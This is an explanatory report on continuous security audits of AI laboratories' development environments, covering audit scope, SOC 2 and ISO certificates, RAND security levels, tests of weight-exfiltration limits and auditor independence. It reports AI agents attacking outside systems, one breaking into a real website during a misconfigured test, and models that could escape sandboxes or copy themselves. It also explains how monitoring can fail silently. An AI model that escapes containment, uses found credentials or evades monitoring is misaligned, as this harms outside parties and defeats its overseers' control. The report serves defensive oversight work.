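# Continuous security audits of AI development environments: what to check, who checks it and what counts as evidence

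## What a security audit of an AI development environment is

An AI development environment is everything a laboratory uses to build and test a model before outsiders get access to it: computing clusters, user accounts, source code, training data, stored models, test sandboxes and monitoring systems. In a security audit of that environment, people who do not run its protective measures examine them against stated criteria and reach a conclusion that a board, a regulator or a business partner can rely on without seeing the evidence. Companies have long bought such audits for their commercial computer systems, but applying them to the inside of an AI laboratory is much newer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) described outside assessment of frontier AI in January 2026 as "one-off snapshots with unknown shelf-life".

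### From the training cluster to internal use

A model is trained on a cluster, which consists of thousands of specialised chips, the software that assigns jobs to them and the storage that feeds them data. Researchers write the training code and submit jobs. Infrastructure engineers administer the machines, and if the laboratory rents its computing, a cloud provider's staff maintain the hardware. Software does much of the routine work through its own logins, called service accounts.

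During training, the cluster saves copies of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The laboratory also makes backups and loads the weights onto other servers to test the model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so every person and program with permission to read any of these copies matters to an audit.

Testing usually happens in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the model's actions away from other systems and the internet. The model often works there as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) divides an agent into the model, the harness built around it, the execution environment and the external tools it can call. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models for dangerous capabilities, describes its testing platform in its *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025).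 The platform has entry points that require a login, machines that run the evaluations in containers, databases for logs and results, a proxy that passes requests to the models and a web viewer for reading transcripts. Its supporting systems are the pipelines that deploy new code, a store for passwords and keys, and an alerting system. METR had about thirty staff at the time, and a large laboratory has far more staff and systems.

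Internal use comes last. Staff use a model before its release, or without ever releasing it, and may let it write code or run experiments. The model can then have permissions on the same repositories and clusters used to produce it.

### Attackers, insiders and the models themselves

Harm can begin in this environment before any customer uses the model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists theft by outside attackers, misuse by insiders and harmful actions by autonomous systems.

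Outside attackers already look for ways into organizations that have access to unreleased models. METR (2026) reported a campaign in May 2026 in which attackers probed its public systems, tried lists of stolen passwords and attempted to phish staff, relying heavily on AI agents to automate the search for weaknesses. They appeared to want money and perhaps access to frontier models. During the same period, METR had mistakenly exposed a database query tool with a bug that could give access to unpublished evaluation data, including some output from sensitive models. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had briefly interacted with the tool, but METR believes they never found the bug.

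Insiders, who already have accounts, may steal or sabotage, or they may take a shortcut that could let someone else break in. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists controls meant partly to limit this damage: phishing-resistant logins, access to most services only from preapproved devices, and a proxy that checks authorization on every request to a model.

A model can also act beyond its authorization. An agent may use a password it finds, leave its sandbox or attack a system that was never part of the test. OpenAI concluded that its own agents had likely attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

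Because of this last possibility, an audit of the released product is not enough. A model that acts can do damage from a vendor's test machine, whereas a customer of ordinary software can reasonably ask only about the servers that will hold their data. The model may also have fewer restraints on a test machine than the public version does; METR's classification of sensitive access includes models without production safeguards. Containing such a model depends on the sandbox, the permissions and whoever is monitoring it. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal deployment and information security, arguing that harm can arise even if a company never offers a model to outsiders.

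Gomez and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that thorough testing of the model is enough. Safeguards within a model don't stop a thief from copying its weights, and findings about a model's behavior become outdated quickly as attack techniques and models change, whereas logging and access controls change more slowly. Audits of the surrounding systems can establish whether a laboratory would catch a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, but not how often jailbreaks succeed. Meserole also argues for working on the surrounding systems because the model and harness fail in ways that are hard to predict, while fixed rules for the execution environment and tool access can contain the damage.

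### What an auditor does with one control

A control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or correct a security failure. For example, a laboratory might bar its evaluation sandboxes from sending traffic to the internet and let them fetch software only from one internal server. This is called an egress control because egress is traffic leaving an environment.

The design of the control is sound if the rule, as written, would stop the traffic. The rule has to apply to every sandbox, refuse by default and deal with side channels such as domain-name lookups, which can carry data out. Operating effectiveness means that the rule worked throughout a period. If an engineer opens the route in March to debug a job and forgets to close it, the design is still sound but the control is no longer operating effectively. To find the lapse, an auditor needs the history of configuration changes, the list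 of exceptions and the results of connection attempts on many days. Gomez and colleagues point to the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident procedures but left known vulnerabilities unpatched until attackers exploited them.

Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a methodical, evidence-based examination in which someone qualified checks what an organization does, records, builds and claims. It gives justified confidence, called assurance, to people who cannot see the evidence themselves. Assurance comes in degrees, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, and professional auditors distinguish "reasonable" from "limited" assurance. An auditor who is allowed to read the egress policy but not the firewall's logs can offer only limited assurance. Even reasonable assurance is not a guarantee. Financial auditors, for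 example, do not undertake to show that there was no fraud, though the public tends to believe that a clean audit rules it out.

Other kinds of examination look at the same blocked route and answer different questions.

| Activity | Question about the blocked route | Who asks it | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Can a skilled attacker get traffic out? | Hired testers, within agreed rules | Whether the block held before and after the test |
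| Capability evaluation | Can this model find a way around such a block? | The laboratory or an outside evaluator | Whether the laboratory's real sandboxes have the block |
| The laboratory's monitoring | Is traffic leaving now? | The team that runs the systems | Whether the monitoring itself works |
| Security audit | Did the block meet its criteria in every sandbox, all period long? | People who do not run it | Anything outside the agreed scope and access |

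A penetration test gives stronger evidence of weakness than of security. If the testers get out easily, a real attacker of similar skill could too. If they fail, a better-resourced attacker might still succeed. Brundage and colleagues warn that imitating a state's hackers is difficult and expensive. They still want active attack to be a core part of security audits, because a checklist will not reveal how several small weaknesses combine.

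A laboratory can use capability evaluations to judge how strong its firewall has to be. Meserole reports that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a complex cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) built by the UK AI Security Institute. A laboratory that tests such a model has reason to distrust a casually configured firewall. But these evaluations test the model, so an auditor still has to check whether the firewall exists.

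### The certificates laboratories already hold

Laboratories do pay for outside security examinations, and their trust pages display the results under the names SOC 2 and ISO 27001.

In a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) examination, an independent firm examines a company's controls against published security criteria, following the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company may add criteria for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. It also describes its own system, including the system's boundary, and lists the controls it relies on. The auditor then gives an opinion on the description and the controls.

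A Type I report covers the design of controls on a single date. For METR, that date was August 1, 2025, and the auditor, Insight Assurance, signed the report on December 16. Insight Assurance concluded that METR's controls would provide reasonable assurance if they operated effectively on that date and if Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform and which Insight Assurance did not examine, met its responsibilities. For the blocked route, a Type I opinion would mean that the rule as it stood on August 1 was capable of stopping the traffic.

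An audit's boundary matters as much as its date. METR's SOC 2 audit covered the evaluation machines, the databases, the model proxy and the alerting, but excluded "developer sandboxes and non-production accounts". In March 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, reachable from the internet behind a Google login. The researcher had built the application largely by prompting an AI, and it contained a fault that silently switched the login off. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key, the credential that lets software call a model. Over three weeks the attacker used up credits worth about $600,000 on publicly available models. METR does not say whether the server was inside the SOC 2 boundary, but a personal instance like this very probably was not. The theft does not contradict the auditor's opinion, which concerned the design of a particular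 platform seven months earlier.

A Type II report covers how controls operated over a period. QuesTek's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 2)* (2026), from a company that makes materials-design software, is a typical example. It covers the design and operating effectiveness of controls from March 1, 2025, to February 28, 2026, and includes the auditor's tests of those controls, whereas METR's Type I report includes only the controls. For the blocked route, a Type II auditor would pick sandboxes and dates from the whole year and look for evidence that the block was in force. This is much better evidence than a Type I report provides, though it still covers only systems inside the boundary.

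ISO 27001 is an international standard for an information security management system, meaning the policies, risk assessments, responsibilities and reviews through which an organization runs its security. A certification body issues the certificate for three years and normally returns every year for a surveillance visit. Its auditors would check that the laboratory had identified sandbox escape as a risk, chosen a control, assigned it an owner and reviewed it since. They examine only a sample of the evidence. The certificate attests that the organization manages security in an orderly way, but not that the escape route stayed closed on any particular day.

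Public documents about OpenAI's and Anthropic's audits describe products and leave it unclear how far the audits cover research environments. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on July 28, lists two government products and eight enterprise products, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the API Platform and the coding assistant Codex. It lists no training cluster, weight store or evaluation sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the latest Type II report covers July 1, 2025, to June 30, 2026, and only authenticated users can read it. Anthropic's help page about its commercial products lists SOC 2 Type I and Type II, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. TX-RAMP's *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), a state document for buyers of cloud services, places Claude for Enterprise in Anthropic's SOC 2-assessed production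 environment.

Some of the audited controls probably extend further than these product lists suggest. A company tends to have one hiring process and one staff login system, so audited background checks and rules for closing leavers' accounts are likely to cover researchers too. However, the public pages of OpenAI and Anthropic do not show that an auditor has tested egress from a research sandbox. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues similarly found that existing external assurance across the field largely does not cover the internal use of models before deployment.

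There is also a mismatch between what such examinations look for and the risk from a model under evaluation. The security commitments in METR's SOC 2 report include intrusion detection against attacks "from users outside the boundaries of the system", but the model starts inside those boundaries.

### Continuous auditing and continuous monitoring

A SOC 2 report covers a past date or a finished period. Continuous monitoring and continuous auditing both track conditions closer to the present, but different people carry them out. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) follows the guidance of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's global association. Under that guidance, management uses continuous monitoring to follow risks and controls in its own operations, while auditors carry out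 continuous auditing, using largely automated tests to assess risks and controls on an ongoing basis. Brundage and colleagues apply "continuous monitoring" to any ongoing watch for changes that might invalidate an audit's conclusions, but here it means only the laboratory's own observation.

For the blocked route, monitoring could be software that reads every sandbox's network logs and pages an engineer when traffic gets out. Continuous auditing could be a program under the auditors' control that attempts a harmless outside connection from a randomly chosen sandbox each night. The program would record whether the attempt failed, whether an alert followed and how long a person took to respond. It would also compare the laboratory's inventory of sandboxes with the list of those that send logs.

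That comparison matters because monitoring data alone can't show that the monitoring works. A sandbox that sends no logs raises no alerts, so on a dashboard it looks the same as a sandbox where nothing has happened. METR had a usage dashboard during the three weeks of the March theft, but it did not show all users the requests that hit rate limits. Staff were also used to huge volumes of legitimate traffic and to spurious errors, and METR was not paying for the credits, so it received no bill that would have exposed the theft. Testing the monitoring with a planted burst of unusual usage might have revealed the gap before the theft.

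Auditing also cannot replace monitoring. A nightly test will find a route that someone left open, but when a model escapes at noon, someone with the authority to stop it has to know immediately. If auditors did the monitoring, they would soon be judging a control they operate themselves. Gomez and colleagues see the same problem in recruiting auditors from a laboratory's technical teams, because those auditors may end up assessing controls they recently helped design.

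Continuous auditing is also expensive to set up. It needs engineering upkeep and digital skills that internal audit teams often lack, and it moves large volumes of sensitive data. The audit software itself needs oversight, which Gomez and colleagues describe as a potential "infinite regress". They rate continuous auditing the least mature of the options for how often to audit, and they leave how to implement it in practice in frontier AI development environments to further research.

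## Setting the scope, the standard and the depth of the audit

Before a nightly test can pass or fail, the laboratory and its auditor have to agree on which systems it covers, what result counts as a failure and how sure the auditor needs to be. They should set the scope first, because a laboratory that starts from a standard can limit the scope to systems that already meet it.

### Listing the assets and the claims

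The auditor first needs a list of everything someone might steal, tamper with or escape from. RAND, an American research organization, names five environments in its 2024 report on protecting model weights: training, research, internal deployment, the public API and copies that customers run on their own machines. Each can contain many models. Brundage and colleagues mention checkpoints saved during training, research models, preview builds for partners, versions tuned for one customer and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product.

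Besides weights, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for protecting research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model, inputs that an attacker could poison, and outputs that an attacker could use to train an imitation.

For every entry, the auditor records who owns it, where it runs, which people and programs can read or change it, which outside company operates it and whether it sends logs. The laboratory's own list will omit anything its staff have forgotten, so the auditor should compare it with records that other people keep for other reasons, such as cloud invoices, vendor payments, login accounts and computing usage. A list of production systems would miss a machine like METR's compromised personal server, but the API key on that server should have appeared in the model provider's list of issued keys.

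The auditor also needs a list of the laboratory's security claims, which are scattered across safety frameworks, model documentation, customer contracts and trust pages. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify such claims and to judge the company against its own policies, the applicable rules and good industry practice. Matching the claims to the list of assets shows which claims can't be tested because no asset is attached to them. It also shows which systems the laboratory has promised nothing about, a gap the board may not know exists.

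### How a narrow scope misleads

An audit's findings can all be correct and still give readers the wrong idea of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means judging the whole company from only a part of it.

A finding about one system can be mistaken for a finding about the whole laboratory, most obviously when the audit leaves out internal-only models. Suppose an auditor finds that every server running the public model blocks outgoing traffic. The laboratory also has an unreleased model, with fewer filters and more permissions, on a research cluster that the audit didn't cover. The finding is true, but a board member who applies it to the whole laboratory could be wrong about the riskier system. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness".

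A similar mistake is to audit the product's security but overlook the company's secrets. A laboratory may protect its public API with logins, rate limits and abuse monitoring, but protect its weight storage and experiment records much less. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

Components that are each secure can also form an insecure system. For example, a sandbox may be allowed to contact only an internal software server, which may in turn be allowed to fetch updates from the internet. Each rule can pass inspection even though together they give a model a route to the internet. To find that route, the auditor has to test the whole path from the sandbox to the outside. The path can change when someone enables a new tool or relaxes a filter, so the faster the configuration changes, the more often the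 auditor has to test it.

Auditors can easily leave out contractors and outside test providers because the laboratory doesn't own their systems. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes vendors with access to information, and additional, less secure copies of sensitive data. If a laboratory sends a model without its usual safeguards to an outside tester, an audit of the laboratory's own sandboxes does not cover the place where that model may be easiest to misuse. The auditor can test the provider, obtain evidence from the provider's own auditor or exclude the provider from the audit. The audit's conclusion should state any exclusion, for example: "We tested the 212 sandboxes that the laboratory operates. We did not test the three outside providers that ran the same model."

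Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the company as a whole, examining its models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. Few auditors will have the time or access to test all of that, but the inventory should still cover the whole company, because readers can only judge a sample if they know what it was drawn from.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

Calling a system secure is not very informative unless we specify which attackers it can withstand. RAND defines five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind an attack. Each has a matching Security Level, SL1 to SL5, and a system at that level could probably withstand attacks of that capacity. The claim for SL5 is weaker, because an SL5 system could only "plausibly" be said to stop most OC5 attacks.

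| Capacity | Comparable operation | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
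| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades | The top priorities of the most capable states | SL5 |

RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Experts then helped score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each vector would be for each class of attacker against an average technology company with basic security. RAND generally assigned a defense to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector it blocks. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for states, so defenses against them first become necessary at SL4. RAND adjusted the results in further consultations.

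The levels are cumulative. SL2 confines the weights to servers and requires outside security reviews. SL3 adds an insider-threat program, software interfaces that make the weights hard to copy and two independent layers of security. SL4 requires hardware-enforced limits on output, regular tests that try to smuggle weights out and four independent layers. SL5 calls for a completely isolated network and eight layers, which RAND considered not yet achievable in 2024.

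An auditor should rate a laboratory by its weakest area rather than average the results. RAND warns that extra investment against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, so a laboratory with SL4 networks and SL2 physical security is at SL2.

Reaching a security level also does not guarantee protection, because RAND's scores describe the chance that a single operation succeeds. If each of 20 independent attempts had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though not all against one laboratory.

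Experts also agree more about the lower levels. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but at the highest levels some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder an OC5 attacker. A laboratory that fails an SL2 benchmark will therefore struggle to dispute the finding, while one that fails at SL4 has more room to argue about whether the missing measure matters.

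RAND's security levels cover only the theft of weights, not covert changes to a model during training. *AI Integrity* (2026), a proposal for defending models against planted backdoors and secret loyalties, therefore calls for three levels of protection against tampering. The upper two are meant to stop the same attackers as RAND's SL4 and SL5.

### Protecting what researchers know

In July 2026 RAND extended the framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) lists 44 attack vectors, six of them new. The new ones include former employees, people who coax secrets out of researchers in conversation, and people who read a researcher's screen over their shoulder. A useful insight may fit into a few lines of code, so it can be easier to carry out unnoticed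 than terabytes of weights.

The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, build on the security levels for weights and match the same classes of attacker. The first two mostly extend ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal data classification, separated networks and insider-threat controls. At ISL4 and ISL5, a laboratory may need isolated facilities and travel restrictions for its researchers. The main principle throughout is compartmentalization, which means limiting how many people and machines hold the complete idea.

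A laboratory can reasonably choose different security levels for its weights and its insights, so an auditor should refuse to certify "SL3" without stating which of them the level covers. Including insights also adds chat systems, shared documents, laptops and internal coding assistants to the inventory of important assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that these assistants may reveal restricted material to staff who don't have permission to read it.

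### Turning the SL5 Standard into tests

RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Thiergart and colleagues wrote something closer to a standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It is an overlay (a set of additions and settings) on SP 800-53, the US government's catalog of security controls. The online edition, the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), lists 43 controls in ten families as of June 4. Both editions are early drafts that concentrate on measures with long lead times, such as buildings and hardware, so a laboratory could meet every control and still fall short of SL5.

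Control SC-7(10) concerns exfiltration, the unauthorized removal of data. Thiergart and colleagues place the weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of the network within one building, and want hardware to cap how quickly data can leave it. The time needed to steal the weights is their size divided by the capped rate. A two-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits, so stealing it would take about 18 and a half days at 10 million bits per second and about 185 days at one million.

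To test this, an auditor could place a file of random data, the same size as the weights, inside the enclave and try to send it through every outbound route, including logs and model responses. Random data does not compress, so compression can't distort the measured speed. The auditor adds up the rates of all the routes, because three links with the same cap would let the weights out in a third of the time. The calculation should also allow for a thief who stores each weight less precisely, because a copy a quarter of the size would take under five days to send at the faster rate. Finally, an administrator tries to raise the cap from a keyboard, which should be impossible if the hardware enforces it.

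Control AC-3(2) requires two authorized people to approve sensitive actions, and for operations on weights, at least one must hold the highest clearance. The storage system's record of every time anyone copied or moved weights is a better starting point for the auditor than the approval system, which shows only the operations that went through it. The auditor matches each entry to two different people, then tries to copy a dummy file with one approval, with two accounts belonging to the same person, and with a service account.

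CM-7(5) allows only approved and cryptographically signed code to run in the enclave. To test this, the auditor submits a harmless unsigned program, then a signed program with one byte changed. Both should fail to start. Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive coding in the enclave, so the auditor should try to open a notebook session as well.

The draft leaves the laboratory to decide how often to test for exfiltration and what bandwidth limit to apply. Thiergart and colleagues list the limit among their open questions. The laboratory has to write down both numbers before the test, or it can declare any result acceptable afterwards. The draft also lets the company's own security chief or site manager certify its facilities. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether this gives meaningful assurance, so an auditor should check such a certificate like any other claim.

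A larger gap concerns threats from the models themselves. Thiergart and colleagues describe a misaligned model that sabotages research or copies itself to outside systems as a distinct form of insider threat, but they include no measures specific to it. RAND's levels were designed around human attackers. The auditor will therefore have to use the laboratory's own commitments and tests like those above to build criteria for sandbox escape. NIST, the US standards agency that publishes SP 800-53, is developing its own overlays for AI systems, which may eventually help.

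### Commitments that an auditor cannot fail

AI laboratories publish safety frameworks that tie a model's capabilities to the protection it must have. In 2024, RAND cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as examples. RAND found that such frameworks often define their levels by the attackers a model should be secure against, but did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. By January 2026, Brundage and colleagues rated information security as fully included in the major developers' policies, though a policy can include the subject without containing anything testable about it.

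A promise to be secure against a certain attacker is very hard to disprove. A discovered theft would disprove it, but RAND notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone finds them, so the lack of a discovered theft proves little. The auditor therefore has to turn the promise into something observable. The commitments below are invented, but each has a common weakness.

| Commitment | What is missing | A version that an auditor can fail |
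|---|---|---|
| "We protect our models against sophisticated attackers." | Which models, which attackers and which measures | Every server holding the weights of the listed models meets each SL3 benchmark, apart from the listed exceptions |
| "Only staff who need the weights can access them." | Who decides, and how many people qualify | No more than 40 named people can read the weights, and a manager has renewed each permission within 90 days |
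| "We test dangerous capabilities in isolated environments." | Isolated from what, and whose environments | No sandbox, including those of outside testers, can open a connection to the internet |

The laboratory has to choose the number of people in the second row. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is cut to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. The auditor does not have to settle that dispute.

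The laboratory and the auditor should agree in writing on a testable version of the commitment, based on the framework in force during the audit period plus any criteria the law imposes. If the laboratory refuses, the auditor can report that the commitment has no testable meaning, which would be useful information for anyone who had relied on it.

### Fixed criteria and box-ticking

Many security professionals distrust fixed checklists because staff learn to satisfy the list, attackers look for whatever it omits, and the audit becomes a paperwork exercise. RAND acknowledges that an overly prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organization's specific needs. Brundage and colleagues see the same danger in financial auditing, where auditors who focus on procedure can miss systemic problems. AI laboratories may be especially vulnerable to this problem, because their systems change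 faster than anyone can revise a standard.

An auditor cannot report a failure without criteria. If the contract requires only "appropriate" security and the auditor finds an open route from a sandbox to the internet, the laboratory can answer that it judged the risk acceptable. RAND observes that under flexible frameworks, different organizations can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what robust security requires. It considers this reasonable when a company is risking only its own money, but a problem when others would bear the harm.

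The objection is a good reason to write criteria as results where possible. "The laboratory has a data-loss prevention tool" invites box-ticking, because buying the tool satisfies it. A better criterion is "A file the size of the weights cannot leave within six months", which lets the laboratory use any method it likes and lets the auditor test the result by trying to move the file. The auditor should also spend some time on attacks that the list doesn't mention. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own criteria and to adjust the scope when problems emerge. The audit report can then separate failures against the agreed criteria from weaknesses that the criteria missed, and new criteria can cover those weaknesses in the next round.

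### How sure the auditor has to be

A Security Level (SL) describes how strong a defense is, while an AI Assurance Level describes how certain an auditor is of that strength. An auditor can be highly certain that a laboratory has only SL2 protection. A claim of SL4 based on interviews and documents may be true, but readers are relying mostly on the company's own account.

Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In hardware attestation, a chip proves cryptographically what software it is running.

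| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to versions of one system, some internal documents, written statements by the company | Capability tests, limited red-teaming, interviews with key staff | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
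| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems, samples of logs, compute records, past incidents, staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests, checking that the audited model is the deployed one, comparing decisions with policy | Negligence; cherry-picked results; basic failures of security controls | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
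| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, systems and relevant staff | Continuous automated monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware supplies |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs everywhere, several independent teams, short-notice inspections | Hardware attestation, destructive testing of sample hardware, attacks on the verification tools | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

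To check that the route out of a sandbox is blocked, an AAL-1 auditor would read the policy and ask the engineers about it. An AAL-2 auditor would choose some sandboxes and inspect their configurations and logs. An AAL-3 auditor could run tests in any sandbox at any time. An AAL-4 auditor would assume that the laboratory might falsify the logs, and would look for proof that does not depend on its honesty.

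Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-1 is too shallow for a development environment. Most of its technical work goes through a model's API, which reveals almost nothing about clusters, accounts or weight storage, and AAL-2 is the first level at which an auditor can detect basic failures of security controls.

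Moving to a higher assurance level is expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and AAL-3 or AAL-4 several million dollars a year. Even the largest of these sums is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. RAND cites nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which is now an old model. Finding qualified auditors and laboratories willing to open their systems may be harder than finding the money.

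In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by early to mid-2026 if the industry invested in standard methods and in ways to protect intellectual property. That date has passed, and it is unclear whether any laboratory has completed an AAL-2 audit. A company that advertises one should be able to show which internal records the auditors sampled and which tests they repeated. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

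A laboratory can use some AAL-3 methods without waiting for a full AAL-3 audit. For example, it can let auditors test every sandbox's outbound connections each night but only sample its access reviews and governance records. The auditors should then state their confidence in each conclusion separately, so that readers do not assume the other conclusions are as well supported as those about the sandboxes.

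## Choosing the auditors and giving them access

An auditor who tests sandboxes every night has to see the laboratory's configurations, understand them and be free to report a failure without losing the job. No type of organization fully meets all three requirements. The laboratory's own audit staff can see the most but work for the company they judge, while outside auditors are freer to criticize but usually see only what the laboratory agrees to show them.

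### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | What it can usually see | What it knows best | Whom it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Potentially everything, if the board backs it | The laboratory's own systems and their history | The laboratory, through its board |
| Security firm | The systems named in its contract | Attacking networks and reading configurations | Clients who may or may not hire it again |
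| Accounting or consulting firm | Documents, samples of records and selected staff | Criteria, sampling and formal opinions | Fees, including fees for other work |
| AI evaluation nonprofit | Models, transcripts and whatever else the laboratory agrees to share | How models behave and how they might evade oversight | Donors, and the laboratory's willingness to grant access |
| Government institute | Mostly models that laboratories submit voluntarily | Model testing and national-security threats | Its government, and the laboratory's cooperation |

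Much of the work of auditing a development environment is conventional. Gomez and colleagues expect ordinary IT and security auditing skills to transfer well to controls such as logging and access, and expect this work to require less machine-learning expertise than testing a model. A security or accounting firm could therefore check firewall rules and account permissions today. It would probably need help judging what a capable agent could do with a permission that looks harmless, which evaluation nonprofits have more experience with.

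Security firms that run model tests for a laboratory may be too involved with its systems to audit them independently. One such firm, Irregular, ran tests in which OpenAI's models were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI, a misconfiguration gave them access anyway, and one model broke into a real website that it mistook for part of the exercise. Irregular then investigated the incident. The firm that built a test environment is well placed to explain what went wrong there, but someone else should audit it.

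Government institutes don't need the laboratory's money, and they may know about threats that a company has no clearance to hear about. But companies can limit what the institutes see. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with the American and British institutes as voluntary. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, so the public had only OpenAI's own tests to rely on. An institute that struggles to check a public model will find it even harder to inspect a training cluster, unless the law gives it a right of entry.

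Qualified candidates of every type are scarce. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI laboratories, noted that few organizations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models.

### In-house, co-sourced and outsourced internal audit

Internal audit is the part of a company that examines the company's controls and reports to the board instead of to the managers who run them. Its head, the chief audit executive, proposes a plan of audits for the coming months, and the board approves it. Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff internal audit.

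A laboratory can hire the whole team itself. This exposes the fewest secrets to outsiders, and permanent staff are best placed to keep nightly tests running. But the auditors may own company shares, hope for promotion and socialize with the engineers whose controls they assess. Gomez and colleagues also cite a 2024 analysis by Schuett, who thought it difficult to keep internal auditors truly independent in a fast-moving company led by its founders. The board can reduce these pressures by deciding the chief audit executive's pay and dismissal itself, and by meeting the executive without managers present.

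The laboratory can instead outsource the whole function. An outside firm looks more independent and can bring in specialists whom the laboratory couldn't hire. But the firm has to learn systems that keep changing, its staff leave with sensitive knowledge, and it depends on the laboratory to renew its contract.

In a co-sourced arrangement, a chief audit executive employed by the laboratory directs outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues see particular advantages in this arrangement because the laboratory can give different people access to different material. For example, outside specialists might test the firewalls while employees examine the training code. But the most secret systems then get the least outside scrutiny. A laboratory could partly correct this by letting one or two carefully vetted outsiders repeat some of the employees' tests on those systems.

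Even a very good internal audit function mainly serves the board, so a regulator or business partner still has reason to want an outside opinion. The external auditor can save time by repeating a sample of the internal team's tests and relying on the rest only if the results match.

### One lead auditor with several specialists

External audits need a mix of skills too. When one organization lacks the necessary expertise, Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or forming a consortium. Usually, a lead auditor would hire the specialists and take responsibility for the overall conclusion.

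The exfiltration test on the weight enclave, for example, would need network testers to look for routes out, hardware engineers to check the speed limit and AI evaluators to advise on what an agent inside could reach. The lead auditor would choose the dates, examine the evidence and sign the conclusion. Without a lead, the specialists could each truthfully report that their part had passed, and nobody would be responsible for finding a route that runs between the parts.

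Subcontracting to specialists only works if the lead auditor understands enough to challenge them. Otherwise the lead is signing conclusions it cannot judge. Each subcontractor also brings in more people with access and another set of business ties, so the rules on confidentiality and independence have to apply to them too.

### Rules for independence

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms of engagement, so that a laboratory cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also propose cooling-off periods before former laboratory staff can audit the laboratory or former audit staff can join it. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which now assess OpenAI, so some of them have an interest in both more auditing and workable terms.

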